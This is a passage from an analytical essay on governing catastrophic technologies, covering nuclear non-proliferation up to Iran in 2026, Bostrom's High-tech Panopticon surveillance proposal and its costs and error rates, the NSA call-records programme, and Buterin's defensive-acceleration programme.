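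The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first, and he refused to give up the veto. The Soviet Union was already working on its own weapon. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it failed in the Security Council.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the closest any government has come to proposing the kind of institution that Bostrom thinks would remove the danger of a nuclear first strike. That institution would order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, inspect as intrusively as necessary, and perhaps keep an arsenal of its own in case a state cheated. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and the world had seen what it did, but agreement failed because each superpower wanted the other to take the first risk. The opportunity was also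 short, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its plutonium did not match its declarations, and it refused their request to see more. A deal with the United States froze its reactor from 1994 until 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, which allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had detected the problem more than a decade before the test, so the failure was in enforcement.

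Iran is the current test of these controls. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*), and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant the next day, when Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign that the United States joined (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

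The strikes on Iran also ended the most important inspections. Iran suspended cooperation and has not let anyone into the bombed sites since. Before the attack it had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment and far more than police have seized in all known trafficking cases. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of this material, meaning it could no longer trace the stock from its last verified position. This does not show that Iran has diverted any of the uranium, but nobody outside Iran can confirm that it has not.

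A second war began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), and nuclear sites came under attack again. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger opposed, to report Iran to the Security Council, which it had last done in 2006. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) expects no action from the council because Russia and China hold vetoes. The council acted on the 2006 report and later imposed several rounds of sanctions. Iran's ambassador argues that the strikes have made safe access impossible, while the IAEA sees no technical obstacle. President Masoud Pezeshkian says that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

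Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that in the quarter before the IAEA's board met on 19 November, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Iran may also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of its parliament submitted a withdrawal bill in September, according to the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV (*Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). In November Ebrahim Azizi, chairman of the parliament's national security committee, said that parliament would quickly pass such a law once the country's leaders decided on it, according to the Russian parliament's newspaper (Парламентская газета, *Fars*, 2026).

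The bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, perhaps by years. But it also gave other governments a reason to doubt that opening their sites to inspectors will protect them from attack.

### The treaty after its 2026 conference

Members of the NPT review it about every five years. The latest conference, which ended on 22 May 2026, was the third in a row without an agreed document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes much of the deadlock to a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping it, while Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

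The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) may be in better shape than its failed review conferences suggest. Its obligations do not lapse when a conference fails, and members still expressed general support for it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that each of the last three conferences broke down over a different regional issue: a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction in 2015, Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026. He thinks review conferences should not focus on such disputes. However, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, an article for the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that members also remain divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

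### Two readings of the same record

Bostrom sees nuclear arsenals as evidence that global governance is weak. The superpowers had 70,000 warheads at the 1986 peak, and about 12,000 remain worldwide. He estimates that eliminating all or most of them could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. He thinks it is unsafe to assume that governments would have done more if the danger had been greater, because a worse technology might also make cheating more tempting. Agreements take years to negotiate, and one reluctant state can delay them, while a new weapon might spread in months.

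Buterin counts non-proliferation as a limited success that cannot last for ever. It can be called a success because nine nuclear states are much better than 25, and the world kept the number down without a world government or cameras in every home. It may not last because machinery gets cheaper and knowledge spreads, so each decade the same controls have to stop more capable states.

Neither reading settles what to do about a weapon that lacks a chokepoint. Nuclear controls work tolerably well because a bomb needs a material with no easy substitute, few sites produce that material, and production takes long enough for inspectors to notice. If any of these conditions failed, officials would have to watch people instead. Proposals to limit AI chips depend on finding a comparable bottleneck. Even where one exists, someone must be willing to act on what inspectors find, and the cases of Iran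 and North Korea suggest that enforcement is weaker than inspection.

Delay is also worth less here than it would be against a virus, since no good defence against nuclear explosions is on the way.

### Why hardening has played a small part

An attacker can usually add warheads and decoys more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors. If a missile defence stopped 90 per cent of an attack with 1,000 warheads, a hundred would still get through, and each could destroy much of a city. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California against long-range missiles. They might stop a few missiles from North Korea but not a Russian attack, and they could not stop a bomb carried in a lorry or a ship.

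Defence can also make war more likely. A state that could block retaliation would have less reason not to strike first, and its rival would have reason to build more missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this argument in 1972 and signed a treaty limiting each to two missile defence sites, later cut to one. The United States withdrew in 2002. In May 2025 President Trump announced Golden Dome, a plan for a much larger shield with interceptors in space, and put its cost at $175 billion.

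Shelters are a better candidate for decentralized defence. Switzerland has shelter places for nearly its whole population, and these would save many people from fallout. They would do little for anyone close to an explosion, and they would not protect cities or crops.

Hardening did matter when it protected weapons. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had forces that could survive a surprise attack, above all missiles in submarines, and Bostrom notes that strategists widely credit these forces with making the Cold War more stable. Concrete silos were less satisfactory, because enough well-protected missiles to guarantee retaliation might also be enough to threaten a first strike. Protecting weapons prevents war by keeping everyone vulnerable to retaliation, so it does not deter an attacker who does not mind dying.

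### Does AI help the hiders or the seekers?

Allison and Herzog expect AI to help both states seeking nuclear weapons and those trying to stop them. A language model trained on scientific papers and technical manuals could replace some of the experienced staff a weapons programme needs, and advise on reactors and centrifuge arrangements. Combined with 3D printing of centrifuge parts, it could help a state avoid suppliers monitored under export controls. Software already helps analysts search satellite images for suspicious buildings and trade records for illicit purchases, and distinguish underground nuclear tests from earthquakes.

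Allison and Herzog define an index equal to P − D, where P is a state's ability to hide a programme and D is the rest of the world's ability to detect one. They set P at 20 and D at 50 today, so the index starts at −30, with detection ahead. They expect P to grow smoothly, because companies improve general-purpose AI for commercial reasons, and then to level off. D rises in steps, because governments have usually improved detection only after a shock such as the discovery in Iraq.

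The index is intended as an aid to thinking rather than a forecast, which is wise because its starting values are judgements. If detection stayed constant and P doubled every two years, the hiders would take the lead in a little over two and a half years. If P doubled every five years, that would take more than six and a half years, and if P levelled off below 50, it would never happen. The model mainly shows how much depends on whether AI removes the slow steps or only the need for expertise.

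Some of the slow steps will probably remain. Even with AI advice, a state still has to obtain tonnes of ore and run thousands of machines to enrich uranium without anyone noticing. Allison and Herzog cite another scholar, Montgomery, who argues that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they have before. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI spreads much more easily than specialised hardware, and that many countries already have people who know how to use it.

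Iran's position in late 2026 suggests that better sensors are a poor substitute for inspectors' access. Image-recognition software can find a cooling tower or a new road, but it cannot measure uranium stored underground. Diplomats believe that Iran's new enrichment plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that the bombing targeted. In November the IAEA told its members that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether the plant held nuclear material, though national intelligence agencies may know more.

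## The High-tech Panopticon: surveillance of everyone

If a weapon had no chokepoint, the police would have to watch people closely enough to stop anyone who began to prepare an attack. Bostrom sketches a system that might do this and calls it the High-tech Panopticon, after the prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century so that a single guard could see every inmate.

### How the scheme would work

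Everybody wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, a small device with microphones and cameras that point in several directions. (The Orwellian name is deliberate, as a reminder of how else such a system could be used.) The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to remote computers, where software works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a 24-hour monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.

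The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag and ask for an explanation or a better view. If that does not settle the matter, the officer can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The few people who ignore repeated warnings face arrest or some other penalty. Wearers may take off the tag only where other sensors can monitor them, which would include most buildings and vehicles.

The scheme also has safeguards against abuse by the officers. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them, and both software and human supervisors monitor what the officers do. Bostrom also suggests a version in which 100 randomly chosen citizens review a suspicious clip with identifying details removed. The authorities would get the full recording only if at least ten thought it worth investigating.

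How well surveillance would work depends on how long a weapon takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid. The easy nuclear bomb in Bostrom's imaginary history would be hard to catch on all three counts. Somebody putting a piece of metal between two sheets of glass and connecting a battery might look like they were mending a lamp, and could finish in minutes. A pathogen that took five people a year to make would give observers much more time, though much of the work would look like ordinary biology.

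The software's programmers could also teach it to recognise the easy bomb only if they knew how the bomb works, so the people who ran the system would hold the secret it was meant to contain. The system would be little use against a method that an attacker discovered before the authorities did.

### What it would cost

Bostrom says that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the authorities could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. He offers this as an affordable price and does not claim that the cost has fallen that far. He also does not say how he measures output. Monitoring the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion), and 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity (about $135 trillion), which allows for lower prices in poorer countries.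 So the claim holds at purchasing power parity but not at market exchange rates, which are the better guide for cameras, chips and data centres because these cost much the same everywhere.

The difference hardly matters for the world as a whole. The world economy has grown since 2019, and $140 for each of today's 8.3 billion people would be roughly 1 per cent of output even at market rates, less than half of what governments spend on their armed forces. It matters more for the poorest countries, where income per person is only a few hundred dollars a year, so somebody else would have to pay for their tags.

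In 2025 the software still cost too much to fit within $140 a year, though not by much. Google's cheapest model for analysing video at the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, cost about 10 cents per million tokens, the units in which input is counted. One frame a second with sound takes about a million tokens an hour, so 16 waking hours a day would cost about $630 a year, or $210 at low resolution. These figures cover a single camera and exclude the tags, the networks and the officers. But cost is probably a temporary obstacle, because the price of a given quality of analysis has been falling fast, a government would not pay list prices, and a simple program in the tag could discard most of the footage before an expensive model analysed it.

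Storing video at one megabit per second, a modest quality, would take almost 4 terabytes per person per year, or more than 30 billion terabytes for everyone, so the system would have to delete nearly everything soon after classifying it. That would help privacy, but the police could not then review a suspect's last few months.

Bostrom thinks that at $140 the Panopticon might save money, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime and cut spending on police, courts and prisons. It might also let people trust one another more. But it would save money only if the authorities used it against ordinary crime from the beginning, and that would make it much harder to confine the system to weapons that could destroy civilization.

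### Eight misses and eight million false alarms

Suppose that 8 billion people wear tags and that 8,000 of them, or one in a million, are preparing attacks. A system that catches 99.9 per cent of the plotters misses 8. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it raises 8 million false alarms.

Whether the world can tolerate 8 misses depends on what each of the 8 can do:

| Deaths from one attack | Deaths if all 8 succeed | Result |
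|---|---|---|
| 1 million (a bomb on a large city) | 8 million | A terrible disaster, but civilization survives |
| 10 million (a bomb on one of the largest cities) | 80 million | About the toll of the Second World War |
| 150 million | 1.2 billion | Bostrom's threshold for devastation |
| Billions (a contagious pathogen) | Billions | One miss is enough |

Such a system would help greatly against city-destroying bombs by cutting the number of attacks from 8,000, which would end civilization, to 8, which would not. It would help very little against the pathogen. To keep the chance of missing anyone below 1 per cent, the system would have to catch more than 99.9998 per cent of plotters, letting through no more than about one in 800,000. The table also covers only a single group of plotters. If 8,000 new plotters appeared every year, the world would lose 8 cities a year.

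The sum is also correct only if the misses are unrelated to one another. But somebody who found a way to fool the software could publish it, and the same trick would then work for thousands of others. A system that had caught 99.9 per cent of plotters might catch very few within a month.

Gaps in coverage are just as serious. A state with 1 per cent of the world's people that refused to take part would contain 80 plotters, ten times as many as the system missed everywhere else. Bostrom writes that if a pathogen could kill billions after one malicious release, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to go without continuous surveillance or something equally reliable. He compares a state that refused out of respect for privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates.

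Fewer than 8,000 of the 8 million people flagged, or about one in 1,000, would be plotters. Reviewing all the alarms would be manageable. Even if 8 million came in every day, 170,000 officers could spend ten minutes on each. At that rate, an innocent person would come under suspicion about once every three years. In the version where 100 citizens judge each clip, everyone in the world would have to judge one every ten days.

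Officers also make mistakes. Suppose they clear 99 per cent of the innocent people and hold 99 per cent of the plotters. This leaves 80,000 innocent suspects and about 7,900 plotters, so one suspect in eleven is guilty. But the officers have also let 80 plotters go, ten times as many as the software missed. Every check that protects innocent people frees some guilty ones, and the more destructive the weapon, the stronger the pressure to skip the checks.

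Bostrom expects the public to accept this once a few great cities have been destroyed. He thinks there would then be strong support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which in this example means 800,000 innocent prisoners. He also mentions a policy of detaining anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. That policy would detain the 80,000 innocent people whom the officers had failed to clear, but not the people whom only the software had flagged, since their chance of attempting it is one in 1,000.

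### Building it before it is needed

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build the surveillance system after a real danger appeared. The network would take many years to construct and make reliable, and winning political support would take even longer, but there might be only days or hours of warning. He imagines that a leading laboratory publishes a paper, and a blogger looking for readers then explains how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. If no city had yet been destroyed, the public might never agree to drastic measures.

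He therefore considers building the means of surveillance and interception in advance but using them very little until they are needed. He thinks much of this may happen anyway, because surveillance is getting steadily easier, people welcome many of its uses, such as stopping child abuse, and companies profit from others, such as targeted advertising. A society could drift to within one step of the Panopticon. Encryption would not prevent this surveillance, because the cameras would see what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

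An obvious objection is that even a dormant police state is dangerous. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in homes that the police may switch on only with a warrant. The authorities might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government could misuse them out of panic, malice or too much faith in its own judgement. Bostrom answers that a careful project begun in quiet times might forestall a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. He thinks that even if the project raised the overall risk of tyranny, that might be worth accepting for general protection against Type-1 vulnerabilities such as the easy bomb.

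Suppose that each year there is a one in 500 chance that somebody seizes a dormant surveillance system and uses it to establish a lasting tyranny. Over 50 years the risk comes to nearly 10 per cent. If such a tyranny would be about as bad as the devastation of civilization, the system is worth having only if it lowers the chance of devastation by more than that. Nobody knows either number. But the case for building the system early is that we don't know when the danger will come, and the longer it takes to come, the greater the total risk of tyranny.

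The system also probably could not lie dormant. Engineers cannot tell whether software flags behaviour as suspicious one time in a thousand or one time in a million until they have run it on large numbers of real people. If the Panopticon had to work on its first day, much of the population would have to wear tags long before then.

### What existing surveillance has achieved

The nearest American precedent for collecting data on everyone in case it proves useful is the National Security Agency's telephone records programme. The agency collected the numbers, time and duration of most calls in the United States, but not the conversations, and kept these records for five years. Before analysts could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find reasonable grounds to link it to terrorism. The analysts could then look at everyone who had been in contact with that number, those people's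 contacts, and the contacts of those contacts.

The public learned of the telephone records programme from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. The fullest assessment of it is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board, an independent body with access to classified files, judged the programme to be of "minimal value" against terrorism. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

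Officials had a better argument in the case of a man called Khalid, who helped to hijack one of the planes on 11 September 2001. Early in 2000, the National Security Agency (NSA) listened to his calls with an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen without knowing that he was in San Diego, which a database of all calls would have revealed. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board replied that the CIA already knew who he was and that he had a US visa, but had neither told the FBI nor put him on a watchlist. The NSA also had the safe house's number, so the government could have asked telephone companies for calls to that number alone.

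Some officials then compared the programme to a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if no burglar has come yet. Bostrom makes the same argument about timing on a larger scale. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board pointed out that the programme had given no warning of three real attempts: a plot against the New York subway, the bomb on an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and the car bomb in Times Square.

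A narrower programme replaced it in 2015 and did little better. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, says that the new programme had led to 15 intelligence reports by 2019, only two of which contained anything the FBI could not have learned elsewhere. Agents vetted a person after one report and took no further action, while the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 because of compliance problems. Although the programme was narrower, a later report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that in one year 14 court orders had brought in 434 million records covering more than 19 million telephone numbers.

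These results show that more data is little help when agencies fail to act on what they have. They do not prove that the Panopticon would fail, because telephone records are a poor substitute for cameras and a lone attacker may have no accomplice to call. The results also fit a 2008 conclusion by the American National Research Council, which the board cites. The council found that automated analysis works well against consumer fraud, but doubted that it could be made to work against terrorist attacks. A bank sees thousands of frauds a day and can learn from its mistakes, but nobody has thousands of examples of people preparing to destroy a city.

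The programme's record on abuse is partly reassuring. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board saw no evidence that officials had used the records to blackmail or harass anyone, and it attributed breaches of the rules to the programme's size and technical complexity. But it also concluded that the law had never authorised the programme. A secret court had approved it since May 2006 after hearing only the government's lawyers, and no judge wrote an opinion explaining the legal reasons until August 2013, twelve weeks after the leak. Officials mostly kept to the rules, but hardly anyone outside could ask whether the rules were lawful. The 100 citizens in Bostrom's scheme would have the same limitation, because they could judge clips but not what the software was told to look for.

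Police now use AI on public streets. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces with live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with photographs of wanted people. The force reported more than 950 arrests and only ten false alerts, or about one per 300,000 faces, which is far lower than the 0.1 per cent in the example above. But matching faces to photographs of wanted people would not help police identify somebody who will decide next month to build a bomb.

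The police in Xinjiang, in western China, have tried to identify people who might become dangerous. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined data from cameras, checkpoints and phones, and listed people it flagged as suspicious for officials to investigate. According to Chinese government documents leaked to journalists in 2019, the platform listed about 24,000 people in the south of the region in a single week of June 2017. Officials sent more than 15,000 of them to "education and training" camps and detained another 706 on criminal charges. People reviewed the platform's suggestions, as they would in the Panopticon, but they acted on most of them, and such review does not protect suspects if the reviewers' superiors want arrests.

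### Tyranny, and the enemies it might make

Past tyrannies have had to worry that their subjects would conspire against them and that their own police would refuse orders. The Panopticon would reveal conspiracies early, and it would watch the police as well. Bostrom considers an especially grim version in which AI police can suppress any resistance and robots can replace workers. Rulers who now refrain from killing their people for fear of revolt or economic collapse would lose those reasons for restraint. He takes some comfort in thinking that they would also have less to gain from killing, since they could stay in power without it and would have plenty of wealth to share. This offers little protection, because it depends entirely on what the ruler wants.

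A single worldwide system would also be a single point of failure. A software error, a data thief or a fanatic among its operators would affect everybody at once, whereas national systems could fail separately. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board quotes the computer scientist Steven Bellovin's observation that nobody can compromise data that does not exist.

Some defenders of Enlightenment values, meaning political liberty and technological progress, think that the Panopticon would make catastrophe more likely. A world government must stay in power to prevent anything, so it would have reason to crush dissent and suppress inventions that might create rival centres of wealth. To stay ahead of rebels, it might also search for dangerous weapons itself. And a government with the power to solve a problem may still not solve it. Most states, for example, spend money on farm subsidies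 that economists have long thought wasteful. These critics would rather have many people inventing quickly, so that someone soon finds a defence against each new danger.

Others answer that this misreads Bostrom, and they are largely right. He leaves the overall judgement open and does not recommend the Panopticon. His sternest remarks concern a pathogen that could kill billions from one release. A weapon that masks or vaccines could contain would not be a Type-1 vulnerability. Still, he says that a general ability to cope with Type-1 weapons would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases already in place before anyone invents them.

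The case for fast progress also has a gap. Doubling the speed of invention would halve the time between discovering a danger and discovering its antidote, but it would not halve the time needed to get the antidote to billions of people.

Correcting the misreading does not answer the claim that surveillance could increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Bostrom concedes in a note that this is possible, for instance if leaders with such powers became more prone to foolish decisions.

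In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism produces a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. Ye Wenjie is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. As a student during China's Cultural Revolution, she sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the state then sends her to forced labour. She comes to despise humanity, and later, at a secret military base, she answers a message from an alien civilization and invites it to invade. If Ćirković is right, creeping surveillance could radicalize more people, and the greater danger would then seem to justify still more surveillance.

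A novel is weak evidence that repression turns people into would-be destroyers, and Ćirković gives no figures for how many it creates. But we can calculate how large the effect would have to be to cancel the benefit of surveillance. A system that catches half of all plotters breaks even if it doubles their number, one that catches 90 per cent if it creates ten times as many, and one that catches 99.9 per cent if it creates a thousand times as many. A thousandfold increase is hard to believe, so the objection is weak against a finished Panopticon that works as Bostrom imagines. It is much stronger against the years of construction, when the system would be intrusive enough to make enemies but too unreliable to catch them. The objection also applies to insiders. In the novel, Ye Wenjie did her damage with the state's own transmitter, and the Panopticon would need a great many officers and engineers.

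Ćirković accepts that if humanity is unlucky enough, something like the Panopticon could be necessary. He would first try to reduce the influence of totalitarian movements and draw people away from them. He would also have researchers map which technologies depend on which others, so that they could identify black balls in advance and avoid developing them. He compares this to a good mechanic finding the fault in a car without knowing every part in detail. But mechanics learn from seeing many broken cars, and nobody has yet seen a black ball. An accurate map would also help attackers find dangerous technologies.

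### Less drastic designs

Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" to guard against abuse. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision, with names and faces removed where possible. Cryptography can enforce part of this. For example, engineers can split a decryption key among nine holders so that any five, but no fewer, can together unlock a recording. If each holder independently had a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that five or more were corrupt would be less than one in 1,000.

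That calculation depends mostly on the key holders acting independently. A government that appointed all nine, or leaders of a coup who arrested them, could get the whole key at once. Encryption also controls only who sees a recording, and the larger danger may lie in what the software searches for. Software that detects the assembly of a bomb could also learn to detect a banned book or an opposition meeting, without anybody having to break the encryption. A sound design would need to let outsiders check the list of forbidden acts without revealing how to make the weapon. Bostrom sees no fundamental barrier to a system that is effective and also fairly resistant to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

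Nielsen has a similar aim, surveillance that leaves people as free as they are now, and calls it provably beneficial surveillance. He wants proofs of safety where they are possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He is hopeful because few people have tried to build such a system. Governments have usually designed surveillance to protect themselves, with little outside oversight, and have rarely divided the work among organisations with different motives. He gives the messaging app Signal as an example of what happens when the people in charge try to put users first.

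Nielsen is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about the average citizen. This is a fair point, but customers can leave these companies, and the companies cannot imprison anyone. A system that stopped attacks would have to combine that knowledge with the power to arrest people, and that combination made the secret police dangerous. Nielsen only sketched the idea, and the research it needs has yet to be done. Some people hope that an AI more trustworthy than any official could do the watching, but then the problem becomes how to design that AI.

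Another compromise is to watch fewer people. In a note, Bostrom suggests that only those on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear tags, or that people under less suspicion might merely lose access to dangerous equipment. By his cost estimate, tags for 8 million people would cost about $1.1 billion a year, a thousandth of the cost of tagging everyone. But if the authorities chose the 8 million by guessing who looked dangerous and found half the plotters, the other 4,000 would remain free, which would be disastrous if anyone could make the weapon.

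Limited surveillance makes much more sense when few people have the means to cause a catastrophe. If only 10,000 specialists could make a pathogen, the authorities could monitor all of them at work without guessing at their motives. Tagging them would cost $1.4 million a year and intrude on very few lives. Like the screening of laboratory staff, the scheme would work only until the technique became easy.

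## Defensive acceleration: Buterin's programme of decentralized defence

Vitalik Buterin calls his programme defensive acceleration, or d/acc. The "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. The "acc" echoes effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement in the technology industry that wants to speed up progress of every kind. Buterin shares much of its enthusiasm. In *My techno-optimism* he points to charts of life expectancy over the past century, on which even the world wars look like brief dips in a long rise. But he doubts that companies pursuing profit will invent things in a safe order, so he thinks people have to choose what to speed up.

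### Four fields

Buterin divides defence into four fields: physical, biological, cyber and information.

Physical defence includes missile shields, but Buterin thinks people underrate sturdy infrastructure. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than from blast and radiation. The satellite internet service Starlink kept Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion, and he would like something similar for electricity, with solar power in every home or village. Solar panels are a better model of decentralization than Starlink, which a single company controls. In 2022 the company's owner, Elon Musk, refused a Ukrainian request to provide coverage for an attack on Russian ships off Crimea.

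In biology, Buterin is mainly interested in clean air, because the most dangerous viruses are likely to be airborne. He compares air filters and ultraviolet lamps to the nineteenth-century waterworks that defeated cholera.

Cyber defence protects against attacks such as hacking, where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is. One of Buterin's favourite tools is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. If a government digitally signs every passport, a passport holder can prove to a website that she is a citizen of that country without revealing which citizen. Her software also generates an identifier that is the same each time she runs it but that nobody can trace back to her. Without learning anybody's name, the website can therefore block a person who opens a thousand accounts. The method does not stop people from selling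 their identities, and Buterin worries that a hostile government could buy them cheaply in poor countries.

Information defence deals with scams and falsehoods, where people often disagree about who is at fault. Buterin's leading example is Community Notes, a system on the social network X that lets users attach corrections to posts and vote on one another's corrections. A simple majority would favour whichever political side had more voters. The algorithm instead tries to explain each vote by a sum:

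vote ≈ voter's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (voter's polarity × note's polarity)

Polarity is a position on a political scale that the algorithm infers from the votes. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its support, and its helpfulness score stays low. X publishes the notes with high scores. Buterin checked some of them and thought the method worked. One popular note, for example, pointed out that a picture of a drone show over Mexico City was AI-generated. But he told 80,000 Hours that notes on the war in Gaza often appeared only after a day, when most readers had already made up their minds. He had also heard complaints that large groups of pro-Russian accounts were voting notes down.

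### Why cheap defence might protect freedom

Buterin argues that better defences would protect political freedom as well as lives. Where defence is easy, a small community can refuse the demands of a stronger neighbour, so free societies survive. If attack is easy instead, everybody has reason to strike first. Either the fighting continues, with a constant risk of catastrophe, or somebody offers protection and then stays in power for good. With better defences, a would-be ruler could no longer use the need for protection as an excuse to take power.

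His evidence is mostly geographical. Switzerland, which leaves many decisions to its cantons and to referendums, is mountainous, as is Zomia, the region of South-East Asia where hill peoples long lived beyond the reach of lowland states. The Eurasian steppe has no such barriers and produced a series of conquerors.

Buterin has chosen examples that fit his argument. Afghanistan is as mountainous as Switzerland and has seldom had a liberal government. Medieval castles also made defence easier, but only for the lords who owned them, and the lords used them to control nearby peasants. Buterin knows this, and says in *d/acc* that he wants Swiss-style rather than feudal defence. Who owns the defences therefore matters as well as how well they work.

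A larger difficulty is that mountains protect people from outside armies, but the apocalyptic residual lives among the people it would attack. The history is better evidence about small states facing large ones than about a city where anyone could build a bomb.

Buterin has another argument for defence, which does apply inside a society. People find it very hard to agree on who is harmful. He learned this while advising Gitcoin Grants, which uses small donations to decide how to divide a larger pot of money among public projects. In one round, some of the biggest recipients were Twitter influencers whom many participants disliked, so he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's share. Many participants hated the idea. He concluded that groups are much better at rewarding good things than at punishing bad ones. Where a defence exists, nobody has to decide who is harmful. Faster vaccines,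 for instance, leave less reason to pursue people for spreading a disease.

### The programmes he rejects

In *d/acc*, Buterin explains his programme by asking what would happen if people dropped one part of it.

Without its focus on defence, Buterin's programme would promote decentralized technology of every kind, including weapons. Some enthusiasts for decentralized AI want roughly this. It might at first stop any single group from taking over, but in a world where attack is easy, it leaves everyone exposed to catastrophe or to takeover by a self-appointed protector.

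Without decentralization, defensive acceleration would lead to something like the freedom tag. Buterin quotes Bostrom's description of the tag as an extreme case of central control. He cites Covid as evidence that central authorities are often the source of danger. Several governments funded research that made viruses more dangerous, and such research may have caused the pandemic, though this remains unsettled. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Compulsory vaccination and distancing provoked a backlash that could last for decades. He sees a milder version of the same fault in biotechnology companies that keep their methods secret and resist public scrutiny.

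Covid is good evidence that central bodies make large mistakes, but weaker evidence that many independent bodies would do better. The World Health Organization also led the campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980, and that required nearly every country to cooperate. Against a Type-1 vulnerability, Buterin's objection succeeds only if a central authority is more dangerous than all the people it restrains. This is quite plausible for techniques only a few laboratories can use, since governments fund many of those laboratories, but hard to believe for a weapon that millions of people could make.

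Many people share his distrust of monopolies. In 2023 he ran nine polls on social media, asking whether people would rather have one organisation monopolise highly advanced AI for ten years or have everyone wait ten years for it. The proposed monopolist was a company, a government or an international body, depending on the poll. Most respondents chose the delay every time, and by at least two to one in seven of the polls. Followers of a cryptocurrency founder are not a representative sample, however. The result also poses a problem for Buterin, because somebody would have to enforce a ten-year delay on everyone.

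The alternative to acceleration is to seek safety by slowing progress. Buterin objects that delay would sacrifice a great deal, since new technology has brought enormous benefits, and that whoever cheats gets ahead unless a totalitarian authority prevents it. He prefers to let the next generation of technology repair the damage done by the last, and gives the recovery of the ozone layer as an example. He stresses that such repairs do not happen by themselves, and that the layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. But that treaty bans chemicals and restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, so it is a case of global governance and supports Bostrom's argument at least as well as Buterin's. It was easier to achieve because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were within reach.

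### Can one field make up for another?

The cryptographer Wei Dai raised what may be the hardest problem for the programme. He expects advanced AI to speed up research in every direction at once. If any line of research produced a weapon with no good defence, that could cause extinction, however well defenders did elsewhere.

Buterin replied to 80,000 Hours that an attacker's advantage in one field does not doom the world, because strong defence in other fields can compensate. Cannons made castles obsolete, for example, but it is not clear that warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.

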